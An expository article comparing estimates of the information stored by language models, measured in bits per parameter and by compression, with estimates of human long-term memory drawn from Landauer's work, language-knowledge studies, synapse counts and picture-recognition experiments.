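# How Much Knowledge Language Models Store in Bits, Compared with Humans

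## What does it mean to say that a person or a model stores a number of bits?

Memory size here means the number of bits that a person or a machine retains from what it has learned. The bit comes from information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Within a few years, psychologists were using it to describe perception and memory. Machine-learning researchers now apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Published estimates put an adult's long-term memory near a billion bits. For a language model, they give a few bits for each of its adjustable numbers, and a large model has billions of these. Whether the two figures can be compared depends on what each one measures, because people use "memory size" for several different quantities.

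### Bits, entropy and code length

One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. A switch with two stable positions can store one bit. Two switches have four joint positions, three have eight, and N switches have 2 to the power N, so the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of equally likely possibilities. A fact that could take any of 1,024 equally likely values contains 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power 10. Ten yes-or-no questions, each halving the list of possible values, would identify the right one. A learner who can only narrow the list to 4 equally likely values would need two more questions, and so has stored 8 of the 10 bits.

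Shannon treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages and considered its meaning irrelevant to the engineering problem. The same applies to a remembered fact. A passport number contains more bits than a gender, as Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) note in *Physics of Language Models*, because there are far more passport numbers to choose from. The count does not depend on how useful the fact is or how much else follows from it.

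Real alternatives are seldom equally likely. An outcome of probability p has a code length of −log₂ p bits: 1 bit for a probability of one half, 10 bits for a probability of 1/1,024. Entropy is the average code length over all the outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Shannon's example has four letters, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 gives more common letters shorter codes, and a message then uses 1.75 binary digits per letter on average. That equals the entropy, which is the lowest average possible for any code that lets the reader recover every message. If the four letters were equally likely, the lowest average would be 2.

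The score on a memory test should account for skewed odds. Suppose half of all people share one value of the 1,024-value fact and the other half are spread evenly over the remaining 1,023. The entropy drops from 10 bits to about 6. An examiner who still credited 10 bits for every correct answer would overstate what a perfect learner had stored by about 4 bits per person, because anyone who knows how the values are distributed already has that much.

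### Before and after consulting the memory

Mutual information puts the subtraction in the locker-room arithmetic above into general form. Let X be the facts and M the memory. Then

I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X | M)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about the facts before anyone consults the memory and H(X | M) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. For the learner with four candidates left, this is 10 − 2 = 8 bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, start from exactly this quantity, with the training data as X and the trained model as M.

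Errors reduce the information a line transmits by more than the number of wrong digits. Shannon considered a line that carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and corrupts one in a hundred. It transmits 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and identifying them would take another 81 bits a second. If the noise is so heavy that each digit arrives right only half the time, the line transmits no information, even though 500 digits a second are correct, because the receiver could do as well by flipping a coin.

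The same correction applies to a quiz with two options per question. A person who scores 50% has shown no stored information, however long the quiz is.

### Why a good predictor is also a compressor

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the code length of the text is the sum of −log₂ p over its tokens, where p is the probability of each token.

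Arithmetic coding turns that sum into an actual file. *Language Models as Zero-shot Lossless Gradient Compressors* (2024) illustrates it with an alphabet of two symbols, A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. To encode the message AAB, the encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and assigns the lower 80% to A and the upper 20% to B. The first A narrows the interval to 0 to 0.8. The encoder divides this in the same proportions, and the second A narrows it to 0 to 0.64. B then takes the top fifth, from 0.512 to 0.64. Any number in that range identifies the message to a reader who knows it has three symbols. One such number is 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary and so needs three digits. The final interval is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 wide, and −log₂ 0.128 is 2.97, or about three bits. The less likely message BBB would end in an interval only 0.008 wide and take about 7 bits.

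With exact arithmetic, the method uses at most two bits more than the ideal code length for the entire message, however long, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Compression therefore depends almost entirely on the quality of the predictions, according to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026). The closer the model comes to the true distribution of the data, the closer the file comes to the theoretical minimum size, as *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) also explains.

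Standard training already pushes in this direction. It adjusts a model so as to reduce the log-loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of the training text, and Delétang and colleagues point out that this amounts to training for maximum compression. A researcher can therefore read code lengths straight off the loss without building a compressor. (Software usually reports the loss in natural logarithms; multiplying by 1.44 converts it to bits.)

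Decoding the file means repeating the same divisions of the interval, which requires the same model. The model supplies the information that the file leaves out, so a shorter code can serve as a measure of memory. Morris and colleagues count a text as memorized to the extent that it can be encoded in fewer bits with the model than without it.

But a model can give a short code to an item it has not stored. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that Google DeepMind had trained mainly on text, to compress patches of photographs. It reduced them to 43.4% of their raw size, against 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. Chinchilla probably did this through a general ability to pick up patterns from context, rather than by having stored the photographs. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training item that states the value of 2 to the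 power 100. A model that can do arithmetic would assign the answer a high probability even if it had never seen it. The choice of the "without" side of the comparison therefore matters as much as the model under test, and that side has to include any general competence the investigator does not want to count.

Entropy describes a source of messages, so it doesn't measure the information in a single message. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, observe that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, even if each message is a long, patternless book. Kolmogorov complexity defines the information in a single object as the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. This length is small for a million digits of π and almost certainly close to a million bits for a million coin tosses. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008)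 explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that no program can compute this length in general, so researchers use the best compressor they have to find an upper bound. For text, that compressor now tends to be a language model.

### Parameters and precision

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Training starts from random values and gradually changes them until the predictions improve. Precision is the number of binary digits, or bits, used to store each parameter. It is usually 32 or 16, and 8 or fewer after quantization, which rounds the parameters to make the model smaller. The number of bits needed to store the whole model is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, and *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) calculates it this way. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 32 gigabytes at 32 bits per parameter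 and about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits.

The file is just as large before training, when it contains random numbers and no facts, so "16 bits per parameter" describes only the file format. "2 bits of knowledge per parameter" is an average. To calculate it, an investigator adds up the information that the model's predictions reveal about some set of facts, then divides the total by the number of parameters. The information may be spread over many parameters, so a single parameter does not necessarily hold two bits about any particular fact.

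The precision of a model's parameters limits how many bits of knowledge it can store per parameter. A thousand 8-bit parameters can be in at most 2^8,000 different states, so they can encode any one of at most that many sets of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li note that a model with 8-bit parameters therefore cannot store more than 8 bits of knowledge per parameter. Training is not guaranteed to bring a model near this limit.

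The two counts can be far apart. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, while the ordinary compression program gzip reduced it to 32.3%. Including Llama 2's parameters, at 16 bits each, makes its compressed version about fourteen times the size of the original. The smaller count applies if sender and receiver already have the model, and the larger applies if the model has to be sent with the file.

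### Four quantities that share one name

People use "memory size" to mean different things, and a toy example helps to separate them. Suppose a network with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each trains briefly on 100 locker codes, each equally likely to be any of 1,024 values. The codes total 1,000 bits.

The physical store is 16,000 bits, whatever training has or has not achieved.

The network's storage capacity is the most information it can hold under a stated way of learning and testing. To find it, experimenters would keep adding codes, train each time until the network stops improving, and see where the total information stored levels off, say at 1,500 bits. Morris and colleagues define capacity along these lines, as the maximum of the mutual information over all possible sources of data. The maximum depends on the training procedure as well as the network, so a better procedure might raise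 it.

The functional content is what the network has learned and can show in its behaviour. Suppose that after its brief training, it gives nearly all the probability to the right value for 60 of the codes. For the other 40, it splits the probability evenly among four candidates, including the right one. The remaining code length is then 40 × 2 = 80 bits, down from 1,000, so the functional content is 920 bits.

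A test may measure only part of the stored information. If it counts a code only when the network puts more than half of its probability on the right value, it will count 60 codes, or 600 bits, and miss the 320 bits of partial knowledge about the other codes.

In practice, a test can miss much more of what a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li cite experiments in which models were trained on invented biographies, each given in only one wording. The models could memorize the text word for word but could use almost none of the facts for other tasks, such as answering questions. A test of recitation and a test of question answering would give very different totals for the same network.

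The physical store is harder to determine for people than for a network. Counts of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, differ by a factor of a hundred, and Ralph Merkle objects in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that the brain is highly redundant and that its many synapses may not all contribute to memory. He prefers to measure what people can show they remember. This seems right for a comparison with language models too, since behaviour is the one thing investigators can observe in both.

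Behavioural tests normally give a lower bound on what a person or a model has stored, because they miss any stored information that does not affect the answers. Adding up the results item by item can also miss information. A learner who remembers only that two lockers have the same code knows nothing about either code alone but has 10 bits of information about the pair. Morris and colleagues prove that, for independent items, the sum of the per-item figures cannot exceed the information about the whole dataset, which cannot exceed the entropy of the trained model. The lower bound fails if the examiner sets the baseline wrongly, for example by crediting lucky guesses or facts that the learner could have inferred.

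The number of bits stored depends on the set of alternatives used as the baseline. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's datasets assigns each invented person a university from a list of 300. If the list counts as known in advance, storing the right university takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2, bits. If the learner must also learn which 300 names are on the list, that takes more bits, which the paper counts in a separate term. Shannon made a similar point about the digits of π, which have zero entropy for anyone who can compute them, but 3.32 bits each if one chooses to treat them as random. Someone who recites a hundred digits from memory has therefore stored 332 bits if the digits are treated as random, but very little if they are treated as computable.

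Experimenters who work with models can fix the set of alternatives themselves. Allen-Zhu and Li generate their facts at random from known lists, partly because the question of how much a model stores has no answer for a single fixed dataset, since a designer could build those facts into the architecture and need no trainable parameters. No such lists exist for what an adult has learned over decades of reading and looking, so an investigator who wants a number has to choose the alternatives.

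## How many bits does an adult remember?

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, used data from memory tests to estimate the learned information in an adult's long-term memory. He made the estimate in three ways. The first multiplies the rate at which people add to long-term memory by the length of a lifetime. The second also subtracts what they forget. The third is instead based on how much an adult has to know to do what adults normally do. The estimates range from 0.5 to 3.4 billion bits.

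Multiplying a rate by a lifetime is a much older idea. Westbury (2015), in *On Counting Wisps*, recounts that the seventeenth-century scientist Robert Hooke estimated how fast he could think, multiplied that by his lifespan, and arrived at 2 billion bits for himself and 100 million for the average person. Hooke relied on little more than his own impressions, whereas Landauer used experiments.

### Input over a lifetime

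In these experiments people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music, and were tested minutes to days later. Merkle writes in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that many of the tests used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory could help someone answer correctly. Often a second group answered the same questions without having studied the material, and subtracting their score from the first group's removed what an intelligent person could have guessed. Landauer converted recognition scores for pictures into bits by assuming that the mind stores each picture as a random code.

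Suppose people who have not read a passage answer 50% of true-or-false questions about it correctly, and people who have read it answer 75% correctly. If the readers are equally unsure about every question, Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives 0.19 bits per question, or about 4 bits for 20 questions. Dividing that total by the seconds spent reading gives a rate in bits per second.

Merkle reports that the rate came out very close to 2 bits a second whatever the material. For someone awake 16 hours a day for 70 years, the lifetime sum is

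2 bits × 3,600 seconds × 16 hours × 365 days × 70 years ≈ 2.9 billion bits

or about 370 megabytes. At this rate, a person who reads 200 words in a minute keeps 120 bits, which is 0.6 bits a word.

The round figure hides some spread. Lesk, in *How Much Information Is There in the World?*, gives Landauer's totals as 1.8, 3.4, 2.0, 1.4 and 0.5 billion bits, which average 1.8 billion, or about 227 megabytes. The first two come from reading and from pictures. Over the 1.47 billion waking seconds in the sum above, they correspond to 1.2 and 2.3 bits a second. (Lesk also credits Landauer with an estimate of one byte a second. That is four times Merkle's rate, and it does not fit any of the five totals.)

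Two assumptions push the lifetime estimate up. The first is that every waking second is as productive as a session of study, although much of an ordinary day repeats earlier days. The second is that whatever people still remembered when tested minutes or days later lasts for life. Merkle thinks the estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten, which seems fair.

### Allowing for forgetting

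Landauer's second route drops the assumption that memories are permanent. In the simplest version, a person gains a bits every second and loses a fixed fraction λ of the store. After t seconds the store holds

M(t) = (a/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

The store grows almost in a straight line at first and then levels off at a/λ, the gain per second divided by the fraction lost per second, where losses cancel gains. With a gain of 2 bits a second and a loss of one billionth of the store per waking second (about 2% a year), it would level off at 2 billion bits, and a person of 70 would have about 1.5 billion. Landauer's third and fourth totals, 2.0 and 1.4 billion, are close to these. Forgetting at this rate roughly halves the 2.9 billion bits the person would have otherwise, which is a small correction for an estimate this rough.

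People don't forget a fixed fraction of what they remember in each period, though. Rubin and Wenzel (1996), in *100 Years of Forgetting*, describe how Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without a mistake, then measured how much time he saved when relearning them after delays of 20 minutes to a month. The savings fell quickly at first and then levelled off. A constant loss rate estimated from the first few days would therefore greatly overstate forgetting over decades, while one estimated from old memories would miss most of the early loss.

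### What an adult has to know

The third method uses vocabulary size instead of rates. Landauer used a dictionary study to estimate how many words Stanford University students knew, then calculated how many bits it takes to specify how a word sounds. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, give his result as about 30 to 50 bits per word.

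Storing the sounds of 100,000 words at 50 bits each takes 5 million bits. Landauer's lowest total, half a billion bits, comes from this third approach, so most of it must cover other things, such as what the words mean and what people know about the things they name. That knowledge is much harder to estimate. Westbury remembers a 2002 conference talk in which Landauer used a new method to estimate word knowledge alone at 400 million bits, or 50 megabytes. Westbury found this implausibly low but no longer remembers how the method worked.

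This method is still a useful check because it has so little in common with the other two. If people took in 200 bits a second and kept them, over a lifetime they would store hundreds of times more than adults seem to need for ordinary tasks. But no list of ordinary tasks is complete, and including the missing ones would raise the estimate of what adults need.

### What people remember and what they could remember

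Landauer had broad uses in mind for his estimate. Merkle quotes him asking what storage a computer would need to mimic human performance, and what sort of physical unit in the brain might hold the information. Hunter published a critique in the same journal, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988). Landauer's reply made a narrower claim in its title, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

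A billion bits is an estimate of what someone learns in an ordinary life, but their storage capacity might be much larger. Mollica and Piantadosi know of no upper limit even on the number of words a person can learn.

A limited memory can always fit new material if it overwrites old material. Some people conclude that human memory has no practical limit because there always seems to be room for more, but Westbury points out that the same argument would make a hard disk infinite.

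Landauer's figure also leaves out some kinds of memory, including working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, and memory for physical skills, such as riding a bicycle.

In *How Big Is Human-Memory, or on Being Just Useful Enough*, Dudai (1997) asked how many items a person's memory contains, including factual knowledge, childhood scenes, recent events and professional expertise. Counting them is difficult because it is unclear what one item is. A week's holiday could be one memory or several hundred. Tests may also miss memories that a person can retrieve only some of the time, so a failure to recall something doesn't show that the memory is gone. Dudai concluded that the capacity of human memory was still a mystery. Even a reliable count of items would not give the number of bits, because items vary so much in size. On a computer, one letter takes about seven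 bits and one picture can take millions.

### The size of a language

Mollica and Piantadosi narrowed the question to what people know about how their language works, which makes the alternatives easier to list, at least for some parts of language. For each part, they estimated the uncertainty of a learner who knows nothing and subtracted an adult's remaining uncertainty. Their best guess for an English speaker is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes.

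| Part of language | Lower bound (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Sound sequences of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Word frequencies | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

To know a speech sound, a learner must learn where it lies on a few acoustic scales. One of these is the timing of vocal-cord vibration, which helps distinguish b from p. The learner starts by treating every value from −200 to 200 milliseconds as equally likely and ends with a narrow bell curve, gaining 3 to 5 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi allow 15 bits for each of 50 sounds.

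For the words themselves, they assume a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms and measure how predictable each one's sequence of sounds is. The simplest model, which ignores neighbouring sounds, gives 43 bits a word. Models that use sequences of two, three and four sounds give 33, 24 and 16. The figure is still dropping quickly at that point, so they guess 10 bits a word, with 16 as the upper bound. Landauer's 30 to 50 bits are in line with the two simplest models.

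To measure people's knowledge of word frequency, Mollica and Piantadosi showed pairs of words to 251 people online and asked which word in each pair was more common. The participants got 76.6% right. The researchers assume that people sort words into frequency levels and make an error whenever both words are in the same level, which gives four levels, or 2 bits a word. This seems to overlook lucky guesses. People who cannot tell two words apart will still pick the right one half the time, so the same score implies only about two levels, or 1 bit a word, which is the researchers' lower bound.

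Syntax takes very few bits. A three-word sentence has two possible groupings, because the middle word can belong with the first word or the last. Remembering which is correct takes 1 bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, so remembering the correct one takes 14 bits. The total for 111 textbook sentences, chosen to cover the interesting constructions of English, is 697 bits. The upper bound doubles this in case linguists could find twice as many independent constructions.

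Word meanings account for 96% of the best guess. Mollica and Piantadosi represent each meaning as a small region in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Learning the word "accordion" narrows its possible meaning from the whole space to a small region, though the learner may still be unsure whether a concertina counts. Distances between words in WordNet, a database of word relations, suggest that learning a word provides 0.5 to 2 bits per dimension. At 1 bit for each of 300 dimensions, a meaning takes 300 bits, and 40,000 meanings take 12 million. The upper bound uses 2 bits for each of 500 dimensions.

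Remembering a word's meaning takes 300 bits, compared with 10 for its sound and 2 for its frequency. All of syntax takes about as many bits as two or three word meanings. A speaker can learn a rule of syntax once and apply it to any number of sentences, but has to learn word meanings largely separately, because knowing what "accordion" means is little help in learning "mortgage".

Meanings still account for 70% of the total in Mollica and Piantadosi's lower bound. For this estimate, they suppose that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with which concept. There are 40,000 factorial possible pairings, so identifying the right one takes 553,809 bits (the base-2 logarithm of that number), or about 14 bits a word.

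The 12 million figure is rough. Adding up 300 dimensions assumes that they are independent, and any overlap would lower the total. The formula also appears to contain a mistake. When the standard deviation of a bell curve shrinks from R to r, its entropy falls by log₂(R/r) per dimension, but the paper uses half of that. Correcting it would raise the best guess for meanings to about 24 million bits, well within the upper bound.

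Vocabulary size is better established. Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues estimate that an average 20-year-old American knows 42,000 lemmas, or dictionary forms, ranging from 27,000 for the lowest 5% to 52,000 for the highest 5%. However, they count a word as known even if the person knows only that it exists, and 300 bits would be far too many for such a word.

Mollica and Piantadosi also leave out several things speakers know, including intonation, the accents of particular people, and which words are likely to follow one another. The last of these is what a language model learns from its training, so 1.5 megabytes is not the human equivalent of everything a language model knows about English.

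The language estimate is compatible with Landauer's billion bits and is less than 1% of his average total. Over 18 years it comes to about 1,900 bits a day, which a child would take in in 16 minutes at 2 bits a second.

### Ten bits a second

Landauer's 2 bits a second is the rate at which people add information that they still remember after a delay. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people handle about 10 bits a second while doing a task, which is a different rate.

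One of their examples is a typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. This is 2 words a second, or 10 characters at 5 characters a word. Counting the keys on the keyboard and taking the logarithm would give around 5 bits a character, but English is so predictable that its entropy is only about 1 bit a character. The typist's rate is therefore

2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second

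Expert typists seem to depend on the predictability of ordinary text, since they slow down drastically when copying random characters. The calculation ignores how hard and exactly when the typist hits each key, because these variations don't affect the task.

Other activities give broadly similar rates. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2 to the power 65 arrangements, so a record-holder who inspected it for about 5.5 seconds took in 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion memorized the order of 52 cards in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. The record-holder for binary digits memorized 1,467 in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second. Zheng and Meister also list some rates well above 10, with 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. The figure of 10 is a round number for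 results that range from about 5 to 50 bits a second.

People who doubt such a low figure often cite photographic memory. Zheng and Meister answer that anyone who had it would win memory contests, and the champions' rates are the ones just given. They also consider an artist who draws detailed cityscapes after a helicopter ride. Even if he correctly drew 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have taken in about 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or 4 bits a second. The hardest case to explain is a 1970 report of a woman who could apparently remember a pattern of 10,000 random dots well enough to fuse it with a second pattern on another day, which would take roughly 100 bits a second. Zheng and Meister doubt the result because no supporting reports have followed.

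Another objection is that people seem to see a whole scene in rich detail. Zheng and Meister regard this as an illusion. Vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, but people find detail wherever they look.

The most important objection for memory is that the brain might absorb a great deal without the person being aware of it. Zheng and Meister discuss kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. This changed the wiring of their visual cortex, but may have involved very little information. If the kittens learned that edges fall within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, they gained log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The same lesson applies everywhere in the visual field, so the brain does not have to learn it separately for each point. This is a good answer for the general statistics of scenes, but it is less convincing for things such as faces, voices or physical skills, where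 there is more to learn and people cannot easily report what they know.

If the rate is right, it limits how much a person can have learned. Someone who took in 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would accumulate about 32 billion bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister add at most 6 billion bits for the genome, which also shapes the brain, for a total of about 5 gigabytes. They describe 10 bits a second as a card champion's pace, but 18 bits a second would give about 7 gigabytes before adding the genome.

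The rate does not show how much of this information a person keeps. The card champion had to remember the order of the pack for five minutes, and may have forgotten it by the next day. At 10 bits a second, 70 years of 16-hour days would add up to about 15 billion bits, roughly eight times Landauer's average total. The two rates come from different tasks with different sets of alternatives, so this ratio is not a measured retention rate. But the rates are at least consistent, since people should not be able to remember more than they take in.

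The rate does not limit the size of the physical store either, just as a slow internet connection does not limit the size of a hard disk.

### Counting synapses

Researchers generally think the brain stores memories mainly in the strengths of its synapses. To turn a synapse count into bits, they need to know how many different strengths a synapse can have.

In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated how many bits a synapse can store, using detailed images of the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. Larger synapses tend to be stronger, so they used size as a stand-in for strength. In some places, one nerve fibre formed two synapses on the same branch of another cell. The two synapses had been through the same history of signals, so any difference in their sizes showed how imprecisely the brain sets them. R&D World reported that the team found sizes could vary in steps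 as small as 8%, which gave about 26 distinguishable sizes. The base-2 logarithm of 26 is 4.7, so their estimate was 4.7 bits per synapse.

That step assumes all 26 sizes are equally common. In a 2024 paper led by Mohammad Samavat, the same group instead measured the entropy directly and revised the estimate to 24 sizes and 4.1 to 4.6 bits. This barely changes the total for the brain, because the number of synapses is much less certain.

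Zheng and Meister multiply 100 trillion synapses by 5 bits and get 500 trillion bits, or about 60 terabytes. Other estimates of the number of synapses run from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion, so at 4.7 bits each the total could be about 50 trillion to 5,000 trillion bits. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* allows 5 to 10 bits per synapse, because both the pattern and the strength of connections can store information, and then divides by 10 for redundancy. With 1,000 trillion synapses, this leaves about 1,000 trillion bits.

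The mathematician John von Neumann arrived at a much larger figure, 10 to the power 20 bits, by counting all the nerve impulses in a lifetime. That figure measures signals passing through the brain, most of which need not leave a lasting trace.

The brain may also store memories in things other than the strengths of its synapses. *Graceful forgetting* (2025) lists other candidates, including the growth and rewiring of synapses, compartments within the branches of nerve cells, the non-neuronal cells called astrocytes, and DNA or RNA. Some of these could hold far more than synaptic strengths do. If they store memories, 500 trillion bits would not be an upper bound.

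### Why the physical store is so much larger

The synapses could hold 500 trillion bits, about 270,000 times Landauer's average total. That is more than 10,000 times even Zheng and Meister's 5 gigabytes, which assumes a century of uninterrupted learning.

Part of the gap comes from what each method counts. The synapse total is the number of bits needed to describe the strength of every synapse, whatever its function, so it resembles a model's file size. Many synapses serve perception and movement control, and genes and early development determine much of the brain's wiring. Memory tests measure only learned information that affects the answers. Zheng and Meister also note that their synapse total is a vast overestimate because it assumes that every combination of strengths would produce a viable brain.

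These differences probably do not account for the whole gap. With 100 trillion synapses and 1.8 billion remembered bits, the brain has about 55,000 synapses per bit. If only 1% of them were involved in memory, there would still be 550 per bit. Lesk similarly calculates 1,000 to 100,000 neurons per bit, but he assumes the brain has 10^12 to 10^14 neurons. The usual count is about 10^11, so his ratio is closer to the number of synapses per bit.

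Landauer thought that the brain stores information quite inefficiently so that it can use it effectively. A telephone directory illustrates the trade-off. Sorted by surname, it is compact, but finding out who lives at a given address means reading the whole book. A second copy sorted by address solves the problem but doubles the space without adding any facts. People can reach the same memory from a smell, a name, a place or a vague resemblance, which may require a lot of such duplication. *Graceful forgetting* adds that a memory that kept everything would still need an efficient way to find what is relevant.

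Another possible reason, according to Zheng and Meister, is that biological learning rules are wasteful. A brain cell can adjust its synapses only by rules that biology can implement, and these may need far more synapses than an ideal code would. Zheng and Meister also mention massive redundancy, although elsewhere in the paper they find little evidence that the brain keeps spare copies of its neurons. In the primate retina, for example, one neuron of each type covers each point in the visual field, with very little overlap. Any redundancy in memory probably lies in how the brain spreads information across synapses.

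Landauer's explanation is plausible, but the size of the gap can't confirm it. Wasteful learning rules would also leave the brain with thousands of synapses for each remembered bit, even if the extra synapses didn't make recall easier.

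## How many bits do picture-memory experiments reveal?

Landauer's largest lifetime total, 3.4 billion bits, came from experiments on memory for pictures. These experiments measure the percentage of correct answers, and converting that percentage into bits requires an assumption about how the mind stores a picture. The same score can give very different numbers of bits under different assumptions.

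### From 612 pictures to 10,000

Most of the experiments use a two-alternative forced choice test. People look through a series of pictures once. Later they see pairs, each with one picture from the series and one new picture, called the foil, and choose the one they saw before. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time on average.

In 1967 the psychologist Roger Shepard reported that people who had looked at 612 pictures for about 6 seconds each chose correctly 98% of the time when tested immediately afterward. On similar tests, people scored 90% for single words and 88% for short sentences. Standing (1973) recounts these results in *Learning 10,000 Pictures* and describes experiments with up to 10,000 pictures.

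Standing showed each group of students between 20 and 10,000 slides for 5 seconds each and tested them about two days later. The group shown 10,000 slides saw 2,000 a day for five days and took the test right after the last session, so the average delay was still two days. This group chose correctly in 83% of 160 pairs.

That score includes lucky guesses. If people remember a fraction f of the pictures and guess on the rest, they get half of the rest wrong, so the error rate is (1 − f)/2. The group got 17% of the pairs wrong, so by this formula they guessed on 34% and remembered 66% of the pictures, or 6,600 out of 10,000.

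The number of pictures retained grew almost as fast as the number shown. It followed a power law with an exponent of 0.93, so ten times as many pictures meant about 8.5 times as many retained. The exponent was 0.92 for words and 0.97 for "vivid" pictures, such as a dog with a pipe in its mouth. Of 1,000 items, the students retained an estimated 880 vivid pictures, 770 ordinary ones or 615 words.

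Standing extrapolated the line for vivid pictures to a million pictures, a thousand times the largest vivid set anyone saw, and predicted that people would retain 731,400. The groups were small, with five people each for ordinary pictures and words and ten for vivid pictures. On the other hand, Standing tried the five-day procedure and found it extremely gruelling, so fatigue may account for some of the errors with large sets.

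Woodman and Polyn (2026), in *Visual memory*, still cite this experiment as evidence that visual long-term memory has no apparent limit. They put the score at over 90% after a week, but Standing's paper reports 83% after an average of two days. The result shows that 10,000 pictures don't fill visual long-term memory, but it doesn't show how much people remember about each picture.

### Harder foils

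Standing chose the foils at random from the same collection, so most looked nothing like the pictures they were paired with. Someone who remembered only that a slide showed a wedding could pick it over a picture of a beach.

Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, made the choice harder. Fourteen adults looked at 2,500 photographs of single objects for 3 seconds each, in a session that lasted 5.5 hours. The researchers told them to remember all the details. Ten minutes after the last picture, the participants judged 300 pairs with three kinds of foil:

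| Foil | What the participant had to remember | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| An object from a new category | The kind of object | 92% |
| Another object of the same kind | Which one it was | 88% |
| The same object in a different state or pose | How it looked, for example open or closed | 87% |

The participants did not know which objects would appear in the test or what the foils would be, so they could not have prepared by memorizing one useful detail per picture. They must have stored several details about many of the objects.

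During the session, they also had to press a key whenever a picture came up a second time. They caught 96% of the repeats and pressed the key for only 1.3% of new pictures. They still caught about 80% of repeats when more than 1,000 other pictures, about two hours' worth, had come in between.

### A random code for every picture

Brady and colleagues converted these scores into bits with Landauer's random-code model, in which each picture gets a random code of b binary digits, regardless of what it looks like. At the test, the foil gets a random code too. If the foil's code differs from every stored code, the person knows the foil is new and chooses correctly. If it matches one, both pictures seem old and the person has to guess.

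There are 2^b possible codes, so the foil misses any one stored code with probability 1 − 2^(−b). With N pictures in memory, the chance that it matches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 2^(−b))^N ≈ 1 − exp(−N/2^b)

Half of these collisions lead to errors. The participants made 8% errors with new-category foils, so collisions must have occurred in 16% of the pairs. This gives

exp(−2,500/2^b) = 0.84, so 2,500/2^b ≈ 0.174 and 2^b ≈ 14,300

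The base-2 logarithm of 14,300 is 13.8, so each picture needs a 13.8-bit code.

For the harder foils, Brady and colleagues add separate digits to the code. A foil of the same kind as a studied object competes with only that object. If 2 bits specify which object it was, a foil matches by chance a quarter of the time, and half of those matches cause an error. The predicted score is therefore 87.5% correct, almost exactly the observed score. Another 2 bits for the object's state explain the third score in the same way. The full code is 17.8 bits, enough for about 228,000 different codes.

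Multiplying by 2,500 pictures gives 44,500 bits, or 2.2 bits a second over the 5.5 hours. This is close to Landauer's rate of 2 bits a second, but only if we count the whole session, including breaks. The pictures were on the screen for a total of 7,500 seconds, which gives a rate of 5.9 bits per second of viewing.

If the code length were a fixed property of memory, it should come out the same however many pictures people study. Brady and colleagues cite two of Landauer's results in support, 10.0 bits for 20 pictures and 10.2 bits for 400. Applying their formula to more of Standing's results for ordinary pictures gives a different impression:

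| Pictures shown | Correct | Estimated number retained | Code length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 19.6 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 95% | 90 | 9.9 |
| 400 | 86% | 286 | 10.2 |
| 1,000 | 88.5% | 770 | 11.9 |
| 4,000 | 81% | 2,490 | 13.0 |
| 10,000 | 83% | 6,600 | 14.6 |

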